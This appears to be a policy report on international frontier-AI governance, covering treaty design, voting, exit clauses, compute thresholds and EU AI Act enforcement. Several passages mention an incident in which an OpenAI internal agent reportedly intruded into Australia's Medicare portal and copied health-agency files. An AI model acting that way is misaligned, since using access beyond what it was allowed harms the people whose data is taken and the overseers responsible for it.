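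Japan, India, Britain and France did not join the call to keep AI under human control, according to The Jakarta Post. Neither did Italy or Poland, DCNews reported in *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Von der Leyen's signature does not commit the French, Italian or Polish governments to support a new institution.

Besides mandatory testing, the leaders wanted companies to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks, and governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification, and call states together when an AI system crosses a capability threshold. The leaders did not ask for a slowdown. They left the thresholds undefined, as the Hindustan Times observed, so states signed without knowing what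 would trigger a meeting or what they would have to do at one.

Stubb told Politico that guardrails would serve both China and the United States. DCNews reports that he would prefer a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear facilities, but would accept one outside the UN so that nobody rejects it just for being part of the UN. Støre hoped that the G7 would take up the subject, as would the G20 when Britain chairs it. Both men were leaving room for the United States, whose president dislikes the UN, to take part.

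None of the signatory states is home to a leading frontier developer, which is the most serious problem with starting there. They could agree on perfect standards and have nobody to apply them to. Their best answer is that developers need revenue from Europe, Canada, Australia and the Gulf, and would find a common set of conditions on sales there harder to ignore than 20 separate ones.

Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks the pursuit of a global agreement is misdirected. In cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said that such an agreement takes years to negotiate while companies carry on as before. He would rather see the European Union and the United States enforce existing European law and the laws against computer intrusion, and hold developers liable. He is right about the delay, but governments can do both,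 and enforcing their own laws gives them experience they can use in negotiations.

Neither the United States nor China has signed since, and no negotiation on the proposed institution has begun.

### Every state from the start

The UN dialogue is already open to all states, and its first session brought together all 193 member states in Geneva, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Under Singapore's proposed framework convention, the same states would negotiate a treaty. Supporters of including every state argue that everyone is exposed to the risks, and that states obey rules more willingly when they helped to write them. Only states that refused to join would be outside, and they could join later to gain a vote on rules that affect them anyway.

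Large meetings are slow, and one determined state can often block them, as the United States, Russia and Israel did in the talks on autonomous weapons. One way to avoid this is a framework convention, in which states first agree on general aims and a procedure, and then add stricter protocols that bind only the states that accept them. Governments protected the ozone layer this way. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained hardly any specific duties, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits on ozone-depleting chemicals two years later.

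Only a few companies made the chemicals, and they were already producing substitutes by the time those limits took effect. Frontier AI also has few producers, but they have no substitute to sell. A process that includes all states could reasonably start with incident reporting and help for poorer countries while its members debate stricter measures.

The best order depends on what the members intend to do. Only the United States and China together can make a limit on frontier training effective, since either could defeat it alone. Rules on what companies may sell need a group of large markets, and middle powers can start work on these rules now. A universal body is better suited to sharing information and deciding what poorer states should receive. Starting with democracies makes the most sense for work that depends on secrecy, such as comparing the weaknesses of unreleased models, and the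 least sense for anything that fails without China.

### What members can offer latecomers

Outsiders will want to know what they gain by joining. Fear of catastrophe is a weak incentive, because if the members make AI safer, states that stay out also benefit without contributing anything. Economists call this free riding. An offer brings in free riders only if members can withhold the benefit from states that refuse.

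Members can share the benefits of AI directly, through access to models, cheap computing power or part of the income. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews several proposals that would go further and move the most advanced development into a joint international laboratory. This is attractive to states without an AI industry, which could gain a stake in work that a few companies now control, but it is hard to sell to those companies and their home governments because they would lose their advantage.

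Shared access is also a safety risk, because a model that helps a hospital may also help an attacker. Members could reduce the risk by serving models from data centres they control, without handing over the weights. The offer of access is weaker than it once was, because any state can download a Chinese open-weight model that is a few months behind the frontier.

Technical help means training testers, paying for equipment and lending staff to governments that have none. The leaders who signed the September statement wanted countries in every region to have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation, and said stronger oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits.

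Offering monitoring as a service would spare a state much of the work. A central institute or a group of members would test new models, watch for incidents and warn every participating government. Australia's own systems missed the intrusion into the Medicare portal, and a smaller state would have even less chance of catching one. The organisation behind the nuclear test ban treaty similarly runs a worldwide network of stations that detect explosions, and it shares the data with states that have signed, including those that could never build such a network themselves.

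Withholding warnings is a poor way to pressure or punish non-member states. If a member doesn't tell an outsider about a dangerous AI agent, the agent could spread through that state to everyone else. It would be sensible to give urgent warnings to all states and reserve detailed test results for members.

A regime can also set weaker requirements for some members or give them more time to comply. The Montreal Protocol, which also restricted trade with non-members, gave developing countries that used little of the controlled chemicals ten extra years to meet its limits. Eligibility depended on a country's circumstances, so no country could get the extra time by holding out. A safety regime that gave easier terms to whoever joined last would give every state a reason to wait.

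Giving some countries lighter duties could also draw developers to those with large data centres. Members could prevent this by relaxing only the duties unrelated to large training runs. For example, a country with no frontier developers might get ten years to set up a testing institute, but it would have to accept the full rules as soon as anyone began a large training run there.

### Votes and board seats

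Members can give other states a say in decisions without sharing any technology, but they disagree about how much say each state should have. If each state had one vote, the many countries without frontier developers could outvote the few that have them. The United States and China would be unlikely to obey a decision to stop training that they had both opposed. But if the frontier states control the outcome, the other states take on duties and risks without much influence over them.

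Weighted voting gives some members more votes than others. In the International Monetary Fund, a country's votes depend mainly on its financial contribution, which roughly follows the size of its economy. The most important decisions need 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States, which has about 16.5 per cent, can block them alone.

The division of votes depends heavily on which measure the designers choose. If votes had followed the number of notable models each country's companies produced in 2025, the United States would have had five votes for every three of China's, and most countries would have had none. Weighting by population would favour India and China, while weighting by computing power would favour any state that hosts data centres, even if foreign companies owned everything inside them.

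Another method is to require two majorities. Under the original Montreal Protocol, tightening the limits required a two-thirds vote, and the parties in favour had to account for at least half of the consumption of the controlled chemicals. This gave the big users a strong position. A 1990 amendment replaced the consumption test with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest, so that neither group could impose changes on the other.

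If the newer rule were applied to AI and only the United States and China counted as frontier states, a majority would require both of them, so each would have a veto. A wider definition that included Britain, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates would remove the vetoes, but the two leading powers might then stay away.

The IAEA gives technologically advanced states reserved seats on its board instead of extra votes. Each of the board's 35 members has one vote. The outgoing board designates some members for their advanced nuclear technology, and the general conference of all member states elects the others with a view to regional balance. A safety body could copy this and also use different voting rules for different subjects. Frontier AI states might have a blocking vote on when to pause training, while all members voted equally on the budget and the distribution of benefits.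 This would give latecomers control over something of value without letting them order the United States or China to stop work.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

Such rules could apply to the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues recommend after reviewing the proposals made since 2023. Under this treaty, strict oversight would begin once the computing power used to train a model passed a set threshold. Auditors would examine the model and the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. The treaty is conditional in that development could otherwise continue.

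The training-compute threshold determines which states have duties. Researchers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. The proposals in the review set the threshold anywhere from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. The EU's AI Act uses the upper figure to identify general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. A low threshold would cover developers in many countries, while a high one would leave most governments with nothing to enforce at home, so joining would require little of them.

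The computing-power threshold would also have to be lowered over time. As methods improve, developers need less computing power to reach the same capability, so a fixed threshold gradually lets more dangerous models through. Some researchers want a review every year and others every few months. A state that signs therefore accepts both its initial duties and a procedure for changing them, which makes the voting rules more important.

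A harder problem is that evaluations cannot yet certify that a system is safe, according to Britain's AI Security Institute, which the review quotes. A model that lacks a dangerous skill in a good test is probably safe in that respect, but one that shows the skill may still be harmless, because answering questions about biology is much easier than making a weapon. Luca Righetti therefore wants tests convincing enough that a positive result would persuade policymakers to step in, such as a controlled trial of whether novices can make a bioweapon with a model's help. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would put the burden on developers to give positive evidence of safety.

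A treaty based on Righetti's approach would let development continue until someone proves a danger, so frontier states could accept it more easily. A treaty based on the other position would probably halt development often, because nobody yet knows how to prove that a very capable model is safe.

If the network had the power to pause work, its membership would also matter. The existing network of government institutes has no Chinese member, and China is unlikely to let a group it doesn't belong to halt work in Beijing. China would therefore need a place in the network before the treaty took effect, whichever states had joined the treaty first.

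### Terms of exit

A state considering joining will want to know how it can leave, because its government may change its mind about the dangers of AI or a rival outside the treaty may catch up. If leaving is impossible, cautious states will not sign and some members may cheat, but if leaving is too easy, the other members gain little from a state's promise to comply and have less reason to make their own.

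Finke examines this problem for an agreement that caps the computing power used to train a model, a method borrowed from a 2025 draft agreement against premature superintelligence. The cap would rise in steps as members became satisfied that it was safe to continue. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer, and found none that set specific conditions for ending the whole treaty. Most deal with a single state that wants to leave early.

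Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a party cannot withdraw from a treaty that doesn't mention withdrawal unless the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental and unforeseen change of circumstances can also justify leaving. Finke thinks the most likely such change is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. On this view, progress by non-members is the main threat to the agreement, and each capable state that joins makes the others less likely to leave.

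Finke judges possible conditions for raising the cap by four criteria. In order of importance, they should track the real level of risk, preserve the members' sovereignty, be easy to verify, and have a good record in earlier treaties. These criteria can conflict. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify but doesn't depend on whether AI has become safe, and developers could spend the waiting period preparing for a rush. A council of experts could follow the risk more closely, but governments might disagree with its verdict and would be less willing to join if it could overrule them.

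Finke's recommendation combines the two. The cap would hold for a fixed period, and a new organisation, set up at the start, would spend that time working out when development could safely continue. Members could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. This spares states from having to agree now on what counts as safe, which they could not do anyway. But they would be accepting conditions they have not seen, so they will look closely at the organisation's voting rules and the withdrawal clause.

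The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a clause of this kind, which requires a member that wants to leave to give three months' notice and explain the extraordinary events behind its decision. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, and the UN still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. The clause gave the other members grounds to protest but did not keep North Korea in the treaty.

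Finke proposes that members of an AI agreement give four months' notice before exceeding its cap. The figure comes from a scenario in which a non-member that was far behind obtains enough chips to train a model at the cap and starts to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so a member that gave notice when the building work began would be free to exceed the cap by the time the rival could start training. With a year's notice, the member would remain bound by the cap for eight months after that.

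A four-month notice period is shorter than those in about seven in ten of the 86 agreements in a study that Finke cites. It leaves the remaining members little time to persuade the leaver to stay or to prepare for its departure. Finke assumes that members cannot reliably foresee or prevent an outsider's build-up of computing power. If they could track large shipments of chips and the construction of data centres, they would have earlier warning and could safely accept a longer notice period.

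## Should a rule attach to the market, the model, the developer or the country?

Rules in a safety regime need a trigger, the fact that brings a duty into force. Lawmakers can attach a duty to a sale in their market, a model, the developer, the data centre where the computing happens, or a country. Their choice determines how early a rule applies and whether it can reach a foreign developer whose home government will not help.

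### Five points of attachment

A market rule applies when someone offers a product or service to customers in the territory. The seller has to cooperate or risk losing the right to sell, and its home government has no say. Countries already regulate imported cars and medicines this way.

A model rule applies to any model that passes a set threshold, whether or not anyone sells it. In California, New York and Illinois the threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, ten times the EU's figure, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The threshold can also be a measured capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose systems that are at most a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks. Officials can also choose the models individually. A voluntary scheme of the Trump administration leaves the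 choice to the director of the National Security Agency, and a US order of June 2026 applied to two models by name. Enforcing a model rule requires the developer's cooperation, since the developer holds the training records and, before release, the model itself. A state can pass such a law on its own, but if the developer and its computers are both abroad, it can rarely enforce the law before release unless the developer or its home government agrees.

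A developer rule covers a company because of what it spends, earns or does, and applies to all its AI work. The company has to report its own figures and conduct. A state can impose this duty on any company with customers, staff or property on its territory, but it may need the home government's consent to check the reports at the company's headquarters.

A data-centre rule applies when a computing cluster has enough capacity or a customer's job is large enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, that required reports from companies hosting clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second. A cluster of that size would need about 12 days at full speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes proposals for international agreements that would cover much smaller clusters. Two would license or monitor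 clusters from 10¹⁷ or 10¹⁸ operations a second, and a third would start at 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data-centre rule needs the cooperation of the operator and the host state, but not of the developer's home government.

A country rule requires a state to supervise every developer under its jurisdiction. It applies only if the state's government chooses to join an agreement or have its oversight system certified. Other states can make that choice more attractive. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests reserving the latest AI chips for those who take part.

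### One model under five rules

Suppose a company in country A trains a model in a rented data centre in country B. It uses the model internally for six months, offers it online in country C, lets a few vetted partners in country D try it, and finally publishes the weights. The company already sells an older model in C.

Country A has a model rule that covers its companies' work at home and abroad, and it has joined a treaty that makes it answerable for that work. Country B has a data-centre rule, Country C has a market rule and a developer rule, and Country D has no rule.

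| Step | Market rule in C | Model rule in A | Developer rule in C | Data-centre rule in B | Treaty duty on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training in B | No | Yes | Reports only | Yes | Yes |
| Six months of internal use | No | Yes | Reports only | Only on a large cluster in B | Yes |
| Online sale in C | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only on a large cluster in B | Yes |
| Trial by partners in D | No | Yes | Reports only | Only on a large cluster in B | Yes |
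| Publication of the weights | Only the offer to users in C | Yes | Reports only | No | Yes |

"Reports only" means that C can order the company to describe what it is doing and can fine it for failing to answer or for lying, but cannot carry out inspections.

The two columns that cover every step both depend on A's government. If A repeals its model rule and leaves the treaty, B can still see the training run, but it may lose sight of the model soon afterwards because the company can run it in a smaller data centre elsewhere. For most of the six months, C would then know only what the company chose to report.

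The older model brings the company under C's developer rule while the new model is still in training. C's market rule would not cover the new model at that stage, because it applies to each product separately. A company with no business in C would also fall outside the developer rule until it started selling there.

Country D is in the weakest position, and a market rule of its own might not help. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, counts a model as deployed once a third party can use it, unless the access is mainly for development or evaluation (Emerging Technology Observatory, *California SB 53*, 2025). The exception is sensible because outside testing should be easy to arrange, but it also gives developers a reason to describe early commercial use as a trial.

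### Market rules and model rules

Market rules reach further, and an American state can apply them without approval from Beijing or Washington. According to Mondaq, the three American state laws cover any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, which includes practically every major developer in the world. New York's law covers a developer only if it developed, deployed or operated the model at least partly in the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

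Rules that attach to the market are weak on what happens before a sale or without one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the problem to ordinary product law, which assumes that development ends before use begins and that the danger comes from customers. AI companies often use their most capable systems themselves before releasing them, sometimes in versions that comply with any request, and may let them write code on company servers or start training runs. A system that stays inside the company produces no customer complaints, and outside researchers and competitors cannot examine it as they would a product on sale.

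A rule triggered by market release can miss internal use entirely. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill US senators introduced in 2025, would forbid developers to deploy an advanced system that does not comply with the bill. Kwon and Casper point out that the bill defines deployment as release outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a very capable system internally for years without the ban applying.

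The Medicare breach is a real case of the same kind, since OpenAI's agent was an internal system. A developer rule could have covered the breach, because OpenAI does business in Australia, but only if it defined an incident broadly enough. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Its definition requires death, injury, theft of a model's weights that causes harm, a catastrophe, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent copying files from a health agency probably meets none of these criteria.

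A rule attached to the model can apply much earlier. On 18 November 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom published expert recommendations that California set baseline standards, require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). California can send inspectors to a company in San Francisco and enforce an order against it. If a company trains its models in Beijing, using these powers would depend on whether the company let testers in and the Chinese government allowed it.

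Kwon and Casper describe a circular problem with model rules that arises even for domestic developers. A regulator needs to know a model's training compute or capabilities to establish that the law covers it, but often has no power to demand this information until it has done so. New York avoids part of the problem by requiring large frontier developers to register before they develop or operate a frontier model in the state, but its register will list companies, not the systems they run internally. The EU AI Act combines market and model rules, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) treats the Act's application to internal use as an open question.

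Market regulators can get some of the benefits of a rule attached to the model by requiring evidence about training and internal use as a condition of sale. But they receive that evidence only after the internal use is over, and a company that never intends to sell the model has no reason to provide it.

### The trouble with computing-power thresholds

Most existing model rules are triggered by training compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) defended it as the best available first filter because it tracks capability and regulators can quantify it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts and that the data centre operator may be able to check it, which is especially valuable for foreign models. But the same report advises against using training compute alone.

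A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028, and 165 above the EU's lower threshold. Both forecasts date from the spring of 2025, so the exact numbers deserve little weight, but a rule written for a handful of models would eventually cover many that are no longer near the frontier.

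A training-compute threshold can also miss more capable models. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at tasks such as coding and search. New methods of post-training, the stage after a model's main training run, let developers shrink the main run about tenfold for the same performance. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer could spend $20 million on the main run instead of $200 million, with $2 million of post-training in both cases. A threshold set between the two models would have covered GPT-4.5 but exempted GPT-5, the stronger model. Epoch AI expected the next generation to need more computing power again, so training compute still mattered, but it had become a less reliable guide to which model was more capable.

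Developers can also use these gaps deliberately. They can train a large model and distil it into a small one that keeps much of its ability but falls below the threshold. Lawfare describes this as a way around SB 53. New York's law originally covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 removed that provision, according to Maldonado's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*. Developers can also use less computing power to train a model and more to run it, for example by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) estimates that an ability which would otherwise take 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴ if the model has enough computing power when it runs. None of the thresholds that Ansari reviewed in the EU, the United States and Britain counts the computing power used to run a model.

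Rules that set a threshold must also specify what counts toward it. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) warns that developers could leave out large parts of their work if the rules counted only the final training run and ignored repeated calculations and abandoned versions. Two countries with the same threshold but different accounting rules could disagree about whether a model is covered. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that regulators still rely on developers' own figures.

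Legislators can update a threshold, but they may be slow to do so. California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions in SB 53 by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. Maldonado prefers a definition based on capabilities, which a federal agency would revise as the technology advances. The relative definition in *Frontier AI Auditing* would need no revision, since it compares each model with the best ones available. But it would stop covering a model after about a year even if the model could still help someone build a weapon, and outsiders could not apply it to a secret model because they would have no way to make the comparison.

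### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that the law's coverage depend on the developer instead of the model. Their sample law would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one, though they stress that the figure is only an illustration. They argue mainly that companies change more slowly than models. When they wrote, five to ten American companies were at the frontier, and a legislature can keep track of ten companies more easily than it can keep track of their methods.

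OpenAI's spending illustrates the advantage. According to Epoch AI, the company's spending on computing for research rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, when it trained GPT-5 with less computing power than GPT-4.5. The estimates are uncertain, but a $1 billion spending test would easily have covered OpenAI in both years, however it divided the money between training runs and experiments.

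Ball and Ramakrishnan also think many of the dangers come from the company rather than any one model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm badly, hire a saboteur, or run hundreds of small models together, each below the threshold. They compare AI companies with banks, where a failure in the firm's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. Drug regulators, by contrast, can approve products one at a time because a pill does not change after it leaves the factory.

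A developer rule also avoids the question of what counts as a new model, which matters when engineers alter a system every week. The company would report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found, and again before any decision likely to increase the risk substantially. Ball and Ramakrishnan think triggers based on dangerous abilities have a worse effect, because a company regulated only when it finds such an ability has a reason not to look.

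SB 53 is a compromise between the two approaches. It covers developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and it imposes stricter duties on those that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Those duties concern the company's conduct, including its security, its internal governance and its own use of its models. A developer can escape the stricter duties by staying below either threshold. A new or state-funded laboratory that spends billions but earns almost nothing would also escape them. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a law could instead cover any company that meets one of several tests, which would be harder to avoid but would bring in more companies.

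LawAI, a legal research institute, argued in April 2025 that compute thresholds combined with other measures were better than thresholds on developers. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* warned that a test based on company size could cover large firms from other industries that were only exploring AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan's wording reduces this risk by counting only work on general-purpose models, but someone then has to separate that work from a large company's other work.

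The more serious objection is that a spending test misses companies that copy methods others paid to discover, or distil their models, and so can reach a dangerous capability for much less than $1 billion. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* reports that Michigan's House Bill 4668 sets its threshold at $100 million a year plus $5 million on any single model. That would cover more of these companies, but any threshold will soon be too high if costs keep falling. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that they have no very good answer for dangerous systems behind the frontier. This is a large gap for an international regime, because the best Chinese models are several months behind the American ones and many have open weights.

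### Checking a foreign company's answers

A company could also divide its research among subsidiaries so that none of them reaches the limit. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already treat companies under common control as one, and that such a split would be obvious in such a small industry. Their reply is convincing for American companies but weaker for a foreign group whose ownership records a regulator cannot inspect, or for a laboratory that receives chips from its government and never records them as spending.

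Foreign developers' spending is hard to verify even when nobody is hiding it. Listed companies publish audited accounts, but these seldom separate general-purpose AI from other research, and a private company may publish nothing. Planned spending appears only in internal documents. Ball and Ramakrishnan mention that a law could count spending on computing alone. For foreign developers this looks better, because chip sellers and data-centre operators keep records that can be checked against the developer's. Ansari cites earlier proposals to have data-centre operators identify their customers, keep records and help enforce the rules. However, Ansari finds no current method of overseeing models in use that would be adequate against a capable state running its own models.

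Internal conduct is even harder to check. SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In the example above, a similar law in C would produce about two summaries during the six months of internal use. Kwon and Casper object that the summaries leave out the underlying test results and that the state cannot independently check them. SB 53 protects employees who correct a misleading summary, but C could do little for an engineer whom the company dismissed in A.

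Illinois has gone further and requires annual audits by independent third parties. A company can invite a private auditor into an office abroad, but often cannot invite a foreign official, so audits may be the most practical check on a willing company. The company's home government can still refuse to let the findings leave the country. Chinese authorities long kept American inspectors away from the audit records of Chinese companies listed in New York. They gave way in 2022, after Congress passed a law threatening to remove the companies from American exchanges. The threat to market access worked, but the inspectors got in through an agreement between the two governments.

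## How can a market regulator bind a developer based abroad?

The European Union has gone furthest in using market access to regulate AI. A developer in Singapore or San Francisco that wants European customers has duties under the AI Act, and the European Commission can fine it or order its model off the market. Article 2 covers anyone who places a general-purpose AI model on the Union's market, wherever they are established. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amendments of July 2026 kept that wording.

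### When a model reaches the European market

Under the Act, the company responsible for a model is its "provider", normally the one that developed the model and put it on the market under its own name. Under Article 3, a model reaches the market when someone first supplies it for distribution or use in the Union as part of a commercial activity, even free of charge.

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model counts as placed on the European market if, for example, Europeans can use it through a website, mobile app or cloud service, or download it from a public repository. A developer that uploads its weights to someone else's repository is still the provider. Moonshot can therefore fall under the Act without an office or a paying customer in Europe. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission will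 base its enforcement on them.

The examples also include a model that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service it provides to others or affects the rights of people in the Union. This could cover some internal use that normally falls outside market rules.

Suppose a developer in Singapore sells its model only in Asia, and a Japanese company builds the model into a product that it sells in the EU. The Commission would treat the Singaporean developer as the provider once the product went on sale there. The developer can avoid this by clearly ruling out any distribution or use of its model in the EU, including inside other companies' products. The Japanese company then becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

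Some developers already try to keep their models out of Europe. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, has released several of its Hunyuan models under licences that do not apply in the EU, Britain or South Korea. Meta's 2024 licence for the Llama 3.2 models that process images gave no rights to people or companies based in the EU, but it let European customers use products containing those models. Meta's exclusion would probably fail the Commission's test, which requires a developer to rule out such products.

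Moving the duties to the Japanese company gives the Commission someone to hold responsible, but that company did not train the model and may know little about its training data or its dangers. If the developer refuses to help, the company's safest course is to choose another model. The risk of losing customers this way puts some pressure on a developer that wants business customers, but very little on one that doesn't care who uses its work.

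A European company that adapts a foreign model seldom becomes its provider. As a guide, the Commission treats the company as the provider if its changes took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary adaptation takes far less, so responsibility for a Chinese open-weight model usually stays with its developer in China, even when most of its European users run versions that someone else has altered.

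### Thresholds and duties

The Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can either generate language or turn text into images or video. Under Article 53, its provider must keep technical documentation, give information about the model to companies that build on it, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content.

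Article 51 presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and Article 55 places stricter duties on its provider. The provider must test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

If the developer in Singapore plans a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a model it will sell in Europe, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold (Article 52). The Commission expects developers to estimate the figure before the main training run, so it can receive the notice before training starts, which is very early for a foreign regulator to hear about a product. But because the Act covers companies that place models on the European market, a developer with no firm plans to sell there can put off the notice.

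The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold, but it has to supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The Commission won't exempt a model because of its safeguards. It might exempt one that is well behind the most advanced models, because the Act defines systemic-risk models by comparison with them, and that standard rises as they improve. A company some months behind could therefore escape the stricter duties with a model that is still dangerous.

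The threshold has also missed important Chinese models. A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. Distillation widens this gap in coverage because, under the guidelines, a developer that trains a model on the private outputs of a stronger one must count the computing power that produced those outputs, but not the power that trained the stronger model.

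The Commission can close such gaps by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Before selling in Europe, a developer from outside the EU must also appoint an authorised representative there (Article 54). The representative checks that the documentation exists, keeps a copy for ten years and answers requests from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. If the developer breaks its obligations, the representative must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives the regulator a contact in Europe who has a reason to question the developer, though the developer's engineers and most of its records stay abroad.

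### Open-source models

Developers of some open-source models don't need a representative or most of the documentation, though they still need the copyright policy and the summary of training content. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use, and let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without paying. The guidelines list limits based on the number of users as disqualifying. Meta's Llama licences, for example, required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for separate permission.

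An open model loses the exemption when it poses systemic risk. A Chinese developer that publishes such a model must notify the Commission, appoint a representative and carry out the same safety work as OpenAI. For a smaller open model, the Commission may have nobody in Europe to contact. That is tolerable only as long as the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones.

### The code of practice

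Article 55 leaves developers to work out what counts as adequate testing or security. Independent experts therefore wrote a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. The legal duties apply whether or not a developer signs the code.

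A developer that follows the code can show more simply that it complies with the law. The Commission will mostly check whether it keeps to the code, and may reduce any fine to reflect the steps it has taken. A developer that refuses to follow the code must explain how its own measures satisfy the law, for instance by comparing them with the code point by point. It can also expect more requests for information and for access to its models.

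The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code restricted innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path, according to Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. Google signed but said it was worried about how Europe's rules would affect innovation.

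DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and the other major Chinese developers are not on the list. They also did not sign a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content, although Meta did. The computer maker Lenovo was the only Chinese company named among that code's roughly 190 signatories, according to Zhang Ying (2026) in *欧盟的“有条件需要”*, an article for a Chinese legal publication. Zhang thinks signing would help these developers sell in Europe, where companies such as Siemens already use Chinese models, but might also prompt China to restrict exports of their most advanced weights.

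Zhang's explanation is plausible, though the developers may be waiting to see whether the Commission punishes anyone who doesn't sign. Either way, most of the companies that signed the code have large European businesses to protect.

### From questions to fines

The Commission's powers over model providers increase in stages. It can request documents and information (Article 91). If the answers are inadequate, or its panel of independent scientists warns of a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code (Article 92). It can then require the provider to comply or reduce a risk and, as a last resort, to restrict, withdraw or recall the model (Article 93).

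Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, points out that a company can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding instead of taking further action. This is probably the most useful power against a foreign developer, because the Commission gets a change in conduct without a long court case and the developer keeps its access to the EU market.

The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101). Christoph puts this at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Article 101 as adopted applies the same limit to refusing information or access, although Christoph gives a maximum of 1 per cent for those failures.

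A developer that gives its model away and has no assets in Europe could ignore a fine, and an order to withdraw the model would not remove copies that Europeans had already downloaded.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties on model providers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models on the market by August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Just before its enforcement powers took effect, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the AI Office to monitor companies including OpenAI and DeepSeek, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026).

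The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm acts as a European representative for AI developers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that the requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia.

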